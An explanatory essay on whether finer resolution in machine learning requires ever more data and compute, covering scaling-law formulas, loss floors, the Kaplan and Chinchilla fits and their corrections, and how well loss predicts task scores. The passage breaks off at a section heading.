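# Is more data and compute the only way to finer resolution in machine learning? How to test the claim against scaling laws

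## What it means to say that finer resolution needs more scale

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. The result is a model, a very long formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. Training starts with random parameters, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions a little less wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have hundreds of billions of parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, the examples are pieces of text and the right answer is whatever comes next.

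Since about 2020, developers have improved language models largely by using more parameters, text and compute. Error falls so regularly with size that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small models and use it to plan large ones. This can easily lead people to a much stronger claim, that a learning system can draw finer distinctions within its domain only by growing without end. A domain is the range of inputs and questions that a model's builders want it to handle, such as English text or the forces between atoms. If the claim is true of a domain, forecasters can predict progress there from budgets alone, but if it is false, funders may be paying for size when something cheaper would work.

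### A temperature range cut into intervals

A model's resolution is how small a difference between two cases in a domain it can tell apart and answer correctly. For example, a steel rail might lengthen by one millimetre for every degree between 0 and 100. A crude model of the extra length divides this range into ten equal intervals and stores the value at the middle of each. It gives 45 millimetres at both 43 and 48 degrees, because both temperatures lie between 40 and 50. With twenty intervals, it gives 42.5 millimetres at 43 degrees and 47.5 at 48, so it tells the two cases apart, and both answers are closer to the truth.

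The finer model stores twenty numbers instead of ten. These numbers are its parameters, and their count is the model's size (N). The finer model also needs at least one measurement of the rail in every interval. Researchers count training data in tokens, which are word pieces in a language model and atoms in a model of materials, and the total is D. Calculating the stored numbers from the measurements takes compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, which grows with both N and D. Scale means data, parameters and training compute together. Beren, a practitioner who blogs about training large models, compares model size to a telescope's aperture and data to its exposure time. Increasing either brings out finer detail and requires more compute.

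Neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI, do not store a table of answers, but Sharma and Kaplan (2020) start from such a table in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* and argue that networks use extra parameters in a similar way, to divide their domain into ever smaller regions. Real domains vary in many directions at once, so halving the width of the regions takes far more parameters than it does for a rail.

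### Loss, exponent and floor

Training tries to minimize the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are on average. For the rail, the loss is the squared gap between the model's answer and the true length, averaged over all temperatures. Ten intervals give a loss of 8.33, twenty give 2.08 and forty give 0.52. Each doubling of N cuts the loss to a quarter, and for any N, loss = 833 ÷ N². A formula like this, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is called a power law. The exponent, here 2, sets how fast the loss falls as N grows, and the multiplier, here 833, is called the constant factor.

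A language model's loss measures how little probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first published in 2020, describes how the loss falls as a model learns. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits per character, which means it gives the correct character a 1 in 256 chance. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the model learns subtler distinctions, and each lowers the loss very little. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" instead of guessing lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character on average. Gwern puts human readers at about 0.7 bits. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in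 November 2026 OpenAI released a record of how the perplexity of its pretraining, another form of the loss, had improved over time, and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development.

The loss need not approach zero as scale grows. Suppose the gauge that measures the rail has a random error whose square averages 0.5. Against fresh readings, forty intervals now give a loss of 1.02 instead of 0.52, eighty give 0.63, and no number of intervals will bring it below 0.5. This 0.5 is the irreducible loss, the part that remains at unlimited scale because the data are partly random. Text is partly random too. Beren points out that a stranger's blog, with its odd word choices and names of friends, contains a great deal of randomness, while a mathematics textbook contains rather little, even though people find the textbook harder.

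Put together, and written for compute (C) instead of parameters, the usual scaling law is

L = a × C^(−b) + L₀

where a is the constant factor, b the exponent and L₀ the irreducible loss. The exponents for language models are small. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives 0.05 for compute, which makes accuracy, if one defines it as the reciprocal of the loss, grow as the twentieth root of the compute.

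### The claim taken apart

"Only endless scale gives finer resolution" packs together three statements, and any of them can be true while the others are false:

1. More scale keeps improving resolution.
2. Nothing else improves it.
3. The scale needed has no end.

The claim that more scale keeps working is the easiest to check. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call a similar claim, that loss falls as a power law of compute, the weak scaling hypothesis. A loss curve that went flat would refute it. They distinguish it from a strong hypothesis, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They think nobody can refute the strong version, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. A claim about finer resolution lies between the two. It requires more than a falling loss, because the model must get the finer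 distinctions right on questions somebody cares about, but it doesn't require unexpected abilities.

One good counterexample would refute the claim that only more data and compute give finer resolution, so testing the claim requires defining what counts as an alternative. The fair test is whether a method gives finer resolution with the same number of tokens and parameters and the same training compute. Choosing better examples could pass that test, as could building known structure into the model, finding a learner that gains more from each example, or spending more computation on each answer after training.

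The claim is unclear partly because "scaling" has several meanings. Beren observes that the industry has applied the word in turn to parameters, compute, data, data quality, further training by trial and reward, and finally computation at the moment of answering. Clear scaling laws exist only for the narrowest sense, in which the loss on a fixed kind of text changes as the model and the amount of that text grow. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised the same problem in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If someone finds a whole new way to train models, he asked, "is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" If the definition is loose enough to count every success as a success of scaling, no result could show the claim to be false.

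The need for more scale could end in at least three ways. The model may come so close to the irreducible loss that little remains to gain, it may find the exact answer, or the user may not need finer resolution. For example, an engineer who wants the rail's length to within a millimetre can stop at fifty intervals.

### What a method can do to the curve

A proposed alternative to scale can act on the formula in four ways, and the rail can illustrate all of them.

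Some methods lower the constant factor in the loss. Suppose the rail never gets hotter than 50 degrees. Half of the stored answers then go unused, and moving them into the range of temperatures that occur cuts the loss to a quarter at every size. Each doubling of N still divides the loss by four.

Others raise the exponent. Suppose the rail's length follows a gentle curve instead of a straight line, and the model stores a short sloping segment for each interval instead of a flat value. Sharma and Kaplan show that the squared error then falls with the fourth power of the interval's width rather than the second. Doubling the number of intervals now divides the loss by sixteen.

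A method can also lower the floor by adding inputs, because error is irreducible only relative to the inputs a model receives. If sunlight on the steel caused part of the scatter in the readings, a model that also takes sunlight as an input can predict some of what had looked like noise.

Finally, a method can reach an exact solution. The original rail follows a straight line, which two numbers describe: the length at zero degrees and the gain per degree. A model that stores those two numbers has no resolution limit, and more parameters would not improve it. Sharma and Kaplan allow for this by treating their power law as a bound, since a function with a simple structure can be much faster to learn. Gwern's example is arithmetic. A network can memorize thousands of sums, or it can learn a procedure for addition that works for all of them. On Gwern's account, large-scale training can itself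 push a network from memorized sums to the procedure, so scale is sometimes how a model reaches an exact solution.

A lower constant factor is easy to confuse with a higher exponent, but the difference is large for a forecaster. Leaving the floor aside, a power law is a straight line on a log-log plot of loss against compute, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by ten. The exponent sets the line's slope, and the constant factor sets its height. A method that lowers the constant factor moves the whole line down without changing its slope. A method that raises the exponent makes the line steeper, so the gap between the old and new lines widens as compute grows.

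The table compares two hypothetical improvements to a model with exponent 0.05. One cuts the constant factor by 10 per cent. The other raises the exponent to 0.06 but gives no advantage at today's scale. Each entry is the multiple of today's compute needed to reduce the loss to a half or a quarter of its present value.

| | Half the loss | A quarter of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
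| Constant factor 10% lower | 130,000 | 130 billion |
| Exponent 0.06 | 100,000 | 11 billion |

The cut in the constant factor is worth about eight times the compute at any scale, but it does not make further halvings easier. Going from a half to a quarter still takes a million times more compute. With the higher exponent, each halving takes a hundred thousand times more, which is still enormous but only a tenth of the increase otherwise needed. In a test at today's scale, the 10 per cent cut would look better, and it would stay ahead until compute had grown about 38,000-fold. Showing which kind of improvement a method offers therefore takes measurements at several sizes, far enough apart to reveal a change of slope.

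### Who holds which position

Proponents of scale hold that general methods with enough compute and data beat clever special-purpose design, a lesson the AI researcher Rich Sutton drew from the history of the field. Gwern states the strong form of this scaling hypothesis, that once someone has an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026) that he still holds a version he wrote down in 2017, that new techniques matter little compared with a short list of ingredients. His list includes the quality and breadth of the data as well as the quantity, so even he does not quite say that only scale works.

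The sceptics also disagree with each other. The computer scientist Sara Hooker questions whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in 2022 and again in Fortune (2025) that predicting words is a poor measure of comprehension and that scaling laws are not laws in the way gravity is. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, and writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that it may generalize better and run more efficiently. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reported that by November 2026 he was saying AI companies had already stopped relying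 on size alone and would not admit it.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who founded AMI Labs, thinks the answer depends on the domain. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that language has turned out to be easy and the physical world harder because it is much less predictable, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He wants models that learn physical regularities and predict the consequences of actions.

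The position of Sutskever, who helped start the age of scaling, is the hardest to classify. He told Patel that pretraining data are finite, that models generalize far worse than people do, and that he does not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later added that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that something important will still be missing. He therefore accepts the first of the three statements but leaves the second very much in doubt.

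## Measuring how error falls with data, model size and compute

Theory does not yet give reliable exponents for real domains, so researchers measure them. They train many small models, plot the losses and fit a formula to them. A fitted exponent can be off by a factor of three even when the curve passes close to every point, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how the researchers got it.

### Fitting a scaling law step by step

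Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, set out a procedure that later studies have mostly kept. In a new domain it goes like this:

1. Shuffle the data and set aside a test set that no model trains on. Divide the rest into portions that double in size, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of the whole, until the largest is several hundred times the smallest.
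2. Build a ladder of models that share one design and differ in size.
3. Tune every rung separately. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, has different best values at different sizes.
4. Vary one resource while the other is plentiful. Small models with more data than they can use show how the loss depends on N, and large models with small portions of data show how it depends on D.
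5. Plot the losses with both axes logarithmic and look for the stretch where the points lie on a straight line.
6. Fit a formula to all the runs together.

Skipping the third step can make error seem to level off when it is still falling. When their language models began to depart from the straight line, Hestness and colleagues took it as a sign of poor tuning. Raising the learning rate and the number of examples per step usually closed much of the gap.

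The usual formula for the last step is

L(N, D) = L₀ + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L₀ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Each of these two terms has its own constant factor (A or B) and exponent (α or β), so fitting the formula means estimating five numbers.

Because the terms are added together, increasing only one resource lowers the loss to a plateau whose height depends on the other. In speech recognition, Hestness and colleagues found that a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. We can therefore infer little about a domain from a flat curve unless model size N and dataset size D were both growing.

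Compute comes in next. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more, so Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated training compute as C ≈ 6ND. A fixed budget forces a choice between more parameters and more tokens. The compute-optimal choice is the split that gives the lowest loss. At that split, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more data:

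α × A × N^(−α) = β × B × D^(−β)

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting both back into the loss formula, as Lu (2026) does in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, leaves a law in compute alone:

L = L₀ + K × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

This is the scaling law for compute given earlier, with γ for the exponent b and K for the constant factor a. The formula for γ implies that 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is always smaller than both α and β. If α and β are both 0.36, γ is 0.18. A training method that doubled β to 0.72 would raise γ only to 0.24, and no improvement in β alone could take it past 0.36. Anyone who claims a better exponent for data should therefore also report what happens to the exponent for parameters.

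Training a full ladder of models takes a lot of compute, but there are ways to use less. According to *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), including the losses recorded partway through training greatly improves the fit. For the usual kind of language model, one run from the new family and a scaling law from another family are sometimes enough for an accurate prediction.

### Six data exponents from four domains

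Hestness and colleagues at Baidu used about 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips that train neural networks. To measure the exponent for data, they searched for the best-performing model size for each portion of the data and plotted only those results.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 |
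| Translating German into English | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 |
| Transcribing speech | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 |
| Naming the object in a photograph | Share wrong with one guess | 0.309 |
| Naming the object in a photograph | Share wrong with five guesses | 0.488 |

Doubling the data cuts the error by about 19 per cent in speech but only 4.5 per cent in word prediction. The two rows for photographs come from the same models and the same pictures, but one exponent is more than 50 per cent larger than the other. The exponent depends on the measure of error as well as the domain, so comparing exponents across different measures can mislead.

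They found that a better design moved the curve down without making it steeper, which is their most important result for the question of alternatives to scale. Two quite different word-prediction networks gave almost exactly the same exponent. Changing the algorithm that adjusts the parameters lowered the loss on character prediction by about 5 per cent and left the exponent at 0.094 or 0.095. They wrote that they had found nothing that affects the exponent, and suggested that future work look at how researchers choose and prepare the data. This evidence comes from a few designs current in 2017, so it does not rule out designs that do change the slope.

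The curves had flat stretches at both ends. With fewer than about 25 images per kind of object, the image models did no better than guessing. With enough data the error must eventually stop falling, but the team reached that point only on toy problems.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the split of a compute budget

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, applied the method to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Scale affected the loss much more than a model's shape did. Making a model deeper and narrower, for example, changed the loss by only a few per cent if the number of parameters stayed the same. They fitted a separate power law to each resource and got exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, the last of which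 Forethought uses. Under the first of these fits, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. They assumed no floor, although they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. By its formula, ten times the compute should go to a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

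Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. They first trained each size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. For their second estimate they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each one, and fitted a parabola to find the size at the bottom of the curve. Finally they fitted the five-constant formula to the final losses from both sets of runs and got

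L = 1.69 + 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

In three new estimates, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73. On the new estimates, a model trained with ten times the compute should have roughly three times the parameters and use roughly three times the data.

To test this, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. At a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, the team also found that the 2.8-billion-parameter model their formula recommended reached a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model Kaplan's formula recommended.

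Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their large disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues gave every run the same long schedule and measured losses partway through, when the rate was still high. This made short training look worse than it is, so at small compute budgets the best choice seemed to be a small model trained for a long time. At large budgets the distortion disappeared, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really does.

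Later work found a bigger cause in how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model begins with a table that turns each word piece in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N, which hardly matters in a large model but does in a small one. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculated that when a model has about 10 million other parameters, the table makes up half the total, and in smaller models it makes up more. As small models grow, the part outside the table grows by a much larger factor than the total, so the exponent fitted to that part comes out too high.

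Pearce and Song checked this by using Chinchilla's formula to simulate models of Kaplan's sizes and counting parameters Kaplan's way. With the published constants, they got an exponent of 0.74. They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table. Changing the learning-rate schedule moved the exponent only slightly, and in the opposite direction from the one Hoffmann and colleagues expected. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also reports that Chinchilla's result does not depend on carefully lowering the learning rate, and that correcting other factors, including optimizer tuning, restores agreement with it. The schedule therefore looks like a weak explanation for the discrepancy, and I see no reason here to doubt Chinchilla's equal split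 between model size and data.

Chinchilla's own constants were less sound. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and repeated the third method. They got

L = 1.82 + 482 × N^(−0.348) + 2085 × D^(−0.366)

The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit because the team averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the lead DeepMind authors confirmed this. The paper also printed the data exponent as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens that rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent. The published uncertainty was also far too small, since an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

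At Gopher's compute budget, the optimal model size is 40 billion parameters under the old constants and about 72 billion under the re-fitted ones, close to the 70 billion that DeepMind chose for Chinchilla based on its other two methods. The optimal ratio drops from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, and γ rises from 0.155 to 0.178. The new constants are still uncertain because a larger B with a larger β fits nearly as well. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2085, with a standard error of 1293.

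### The same five points, with and without a floor

Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.05 and Chinchilla's of 0.178 after the re-fit can describe nearly the same data, although they seem to imply very different rates of improvement for language models.

If the re-fitted formula is exactly right, compute-optimal models trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs would have losses of 3.49, 2.93, 2.55, 2.31 and 2.14 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose someone who doesn't know the formula has only these five points, and chooses a floor, subtracts it from each loss and fits a straight line on a log-log plot. The table shows the result for four choices of floor, the third of which is the true one.

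| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest miss at any point | Predicted loss at 10²⁶ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 3.5% | 1.27 |
| 1.60 | 0.136 | 1.5% | 1.75 |
| 1.82 | 0.178 | 0% | 1.88 |
| 2.00 | 0.253 | 3.7% | 2.02 |

With no floor, the exponent is 0.053, almost exactly what Kaplan and colleagues reported, and the line is within 3.5 per cent of every point. That error is within the noise of a single run, since *A Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that different random starting parameters can change the loss by up to 4 per cent. Pearce and Song attribute the gap between the two published exponents to the missing floor, the small models and the uncounted embeddings, and recommend that researchers always include a floor.

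The forecasts in the last column differ widely. The fit without a floor predicts a loss of 1.27 at 10²⁶ FLOPs, well below the floor in the formula that generated the points. Its predictions drop below that floor at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, less compute than was used to train Gopher.

The larger exponent here applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, so it does not mean faster progress. Between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs that part shrinks by 34 per cent, while the whole loss shrinks by 7 per cent. Anyone comparing exponents across papers, or assessing a claim that a new method has "improved the exponent", should first check whether both fits include a floor.

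In the fit without a floor, the first and last points lie above the line and the middle three lie below it, so the true curve bends. Repeating each run with different random starts and extending the ladder by another factor of ten or a hundred would make the bend clear. Even then, the floor would be an extrapolation. Estimates of the floor from the original Chinchilla fit and the re-fit differ by 0.12, which is more than half of the loss that could still be removed at 10²³ FLOPs according to the re-fit.

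### Other errors in the fit

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed published scaling laws and traced conflicting conclusions to the choice of equation, the training setup and the method of optimization. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in Chinchilla's popular second method, which fits a parabola to loss against model size at a fixed compute budget. The real curve is only roughly a parabola, and when α and β, the exponents for model size and data in Chinchilla's formula, differ, the parabola's lowest point sits slightly to one side of the true one. Even on noise-free data generated from Chinchilla's published formula, the method got the best model size wrong by 4 per cent when the sizes ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one. It got the rate at which the best size grows with compute right.

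On real data the errors can be larger. When Czech and colleagues applied the parabola method to the published runs for Meta's Llama 3, it recommended about 60 per cent more tokens than a direct fit did. They estimate that at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model this mistake wastes 6.5 per cent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. The main cause was that the model sizes in Meta's runs were not spread evenly around the best size. Many researchers avoid the direct fit because they consider it unstable. A simple remedy is to search only over α and β, instead of all five parameters, and use ordinary linear regression to find the best L₀, A and B for each pair.

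The formula has a limited range. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that researchers calibrated it for training with plentiful data, in which the model sees each example once. A laboratory or hospital with a small dataset will show the model the same examples many times, and D then no longer measures how much data is available to learn from.

### Where curves flatten outside language

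Data limits of this kind matter in most other domains, where recent evidence is thinner than for language. Google researchers fitted a scaling law to readings from wearable devices. They trained models of four sizes, from 2 to 328 million parameters, to fill in hidden stretches of a recording, using up to 40 million hours of data. According to Empirical Health's *LLM-style scaling laws hold for sensor data*, the loss followed a power law and then flattened at about 10 million hours and 100 million parameters. Empirical Health trains its own wearable model and sees the early plateau as an opening for small companies. The evidence for the plateau in model size is also weak, since only one of the four models had more than 110 million parameters. If the plateau is real, resolution on this training task stops improving with scale at a size that a small team can afford.

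Particle physics gives a different result. At the Large Hadron Collider, quarks turn into sprays of particles called jets, and physicists train models to identify which kind of quark produced each jet. In *Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics*, Vigl (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to this task, then tested it with a run of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs on 7.7 billion jets, several hundred times the compute used for current models. The result followed the fitted curve and showed no sign of having reached the error floor. Vigl estimates that the best existing model can still be improved 10- to 50-fold. Earlier progress in the field came mainly from better designs and inputs.

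Vigl also found that the floor L₀ dropped when the model received more of the detector's raw measurements, and more compute could then reach the new floor. The physicists' data come from simulations, which cost money to run, so his budget includes the cost of producing each example and of using the finished model when he works out the best split between model size and data. Expensive examples favour larger models trained on less data. Repeating old examples is a poor substitute for new ones, since spending ten times the compute on repeats is worth at most three times as much data.

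Fitting a scaling law requires training a series of models at different scales, and in chemistry the difficulty is getting enough compute to do this at all. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) trained MIST, a family of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, on written descriptions of molecules. The usual fit works only if every model in the series is well tuned. They let some models be badly tuned and added penalty terms to the formula to estimate how much loss the bad settings caused. This saved about 10 petaflop-days (nearly 10²¹ operations), roughly nine-tenths of the compute that the usual search for good settings would have used.

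They also use the exponents to judge the data. In a compute-optimal series, the number of training examples D grows in proportion to N^(α/β), where N is the number of parameters, so α/β determines how quickly the data must grow with model size. An unusual ratio can be a sign that the dataset is too narrow. One MIST model has 28 million parameters and trained on 245 million molecules, and another has 1.8 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion molecules. The larger model has about 64 times the parameters and trained on about 8 times the molecules, which would put α/β near one half if both runs were compute-optimal. The pretraining molecules had limited diversity, so the ratio may reflect that collection more than chemistry in general.

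The effect of model size is easiest to isolate when data is not limited. *Predicting the Encoding Error of SIRENs* (Vonderfecht and Liu, 2024) studies small networks that each store a single picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, and it trains on every pixel, so its error depends mostly on its size. Doubling the number of parameters improved accuracy by about 2 decibels, on a scale where 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in squared error. Each doubling therefore cut the squared error by about 37 per cent, which means that squared error fell roughly in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.66.

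That rule holds only over a limited range of sizes, and the line bends for networks far larger or smaller. The network design alone does not determine the exponent. In a test of identical networks on six photographs, one photograph gave a clearly steeper line than the other five.

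## Checking whether a lower loss means finer distinctions on real tasks

A scaling law predicts the average loss over every token in a test text, but the distinctions users want a model to get right may take up very few of those tokens. Suppose a pharmacist needs a model to tell two similarly named drugs apart, and the choice arises once in every 10,000 tokens. A model that goes from guessing between the two names to always picking the right one saves one bit each time, which lowers its average loss by 0.0001 bits per token. By comparison, raising the compute from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOPs lowers the loss by more than 0.2 bits per token under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula.

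Average test scores can hide rare distinctions in the same way. In *The changing space of optimization*, a set of lecture slides, Hooker describes experiments in which researchers deleted 90 per cent of a trained image network's parameters. Overall performance fell by only about 3 per cent, but the damage in such experiments falls on rare and unusual examples. She argues that most of a network's parameters are used to handle that small share of the data. If so, adding parameters does give finer resolution, but it takes a great many of them, and the average score barely changes.

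### Plotting task scores against loss and compute

To check a domain, take a set of models, measure the loss and the task score of each, and make two plots. The plot of score against loss shows whether the quantity that scaling laws predict has much to do with the task. The plot of score against compute shows what the next improvement costs. In the best case, score and loss follow a simple formula:

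score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

Researchers fit the constants a, b and c separately for each task. A forecaster can then use the scaling law to predict loss from compute, and this formula to predict the score from loss.

Detecting a slope requires enough models, spread over a wide enough range of compute. Suppose each doubling of compute adds one point to a test score, while chance moves each score by about two points. Five models, each with twice the compute of the one before, give a slope with a standard error of 0.63 points per doubling, so a researcher could easily mistake the true slope for zero. Training two models at each size cuts the error to 0.45. Keeping five models but making each step fourfold cuts it to 0.32, though the largest model then needs 16 times as much compute as the largest in the doubling design.

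Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted score against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

Some of these failures come from the measurements. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together, while another group's models, with a wider range of losses, showed one. CommonsenseQA gave a clean curve in one study and a curve that changed direction in the other, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. So the 39 per cent is the share of tasks on which current practice gives a usable curve, and scale may help on many of the others.

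The relation between loss and task score also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, models trained on two different collections of text lay on the same curve of score against loss for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage. When they measured it on computer code, the models from one collection looked much better, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. According to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), the training data determine how loss on one kind of text translates into loss on another, while model size has almost no effect. The curve of score against loss therefore has to be measured again for each new mix of training data.

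Differences in training settings can also make loss an unreliable guide to performance on later tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models trained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters during training. Models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better on later tasks, but in three of the five groups some models with a lower loss did worse. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that pretraining loss fell steadily as chemical language models and their datasets grew, but in some settings it did not predict how well the models did on later tasks.

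Averaging the loss is part of what makes task accuracy hard to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks. Its predictions were on average 39 per cent better than those of the usual formula, and it also beat similar networks that received only the average loss. A forecaster who has more detailed losses therefore has reason to keep them.

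### What people mean by "scaling breaks down"

People use this phrase for several different claims, and each would show up in a different place.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Loss has left the fitted line | Loss minus the floor, plotted against compute on log axes, bends away from a straight line |
| Loss is on the line, but tasks no longer improve | Score plotted against loss goes flat |
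| Tasks improve too slowly to pay | Score still rises with compute, but each point costs more than it is worth |
| Better data does not help either | One of the failures above persists after a change of training data |
| Nothing gains from scale | Pretraining, reasoning training and agents that use a computer all stop improving |

OpenAI's record of its pretraining perplexity is relevant only to the first of these claims. Even for that claim, you can't conclude anything from a flat-looking curve until you subtract the irreducible loss.

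If scores go flat while loss keeps falling, more scale has stopped improving resolution on that task, whatever the scaling law predicts. If scores rise too slowly to justify the cost, scale still works, but a funder may have no reason to pay for it. Whether the gain is worth the cost can depend on the buyer, since an extra point of accuracy may be worth a great deal to a drug company and almost nothing to a chatbot maker.

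### Small new models that beat large old ones

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that performance on actual tasks often follows irregular curves. As evidence, she points out that small new models now routinely beat much larger old ones. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B.

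In her earlier essay on compute thresholds, Hooker also tracked a public leaderboard for open models. The best daily scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. She acknowledges that some skills scale regularly, such as code generation, which has followed a fairly predictable power law over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

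Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on the essay, takes it as evidence that returns to scale are diminishing. The comparisons cannot show this, because they change the training recipe along with the size. Hooker credits the small models' gains to better data, further training on following instructions, and training on the outputs of larger models, which requires a larger model to exist first. To find out whether size still helps, a researcher has to change the size and keep the recipe fixed.

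Parameter counts also exaggerate the difference in scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that when answering users makes up a large part of a developer's costs, the developer can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens. Training compute rose between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, although the number of parameters did not. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, a model with a twentieth of the parameters, trained on five times the tokens, uses about a quarter of the compute.

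Hooker acknowledges in her slides that the largest models rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The highest-ranked model of known size when she gave the lecture had 685 billion parameters. Her evidence therefore counts much more against the claim that only scale improves a model than against the claim that scale helps. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also notes that smaller models with curated data or a different design sometimes beat larger ones trained on more tokens, and it analyses 92 open models to estimate how much such choices contribute.

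### Why some skills appear suddenly

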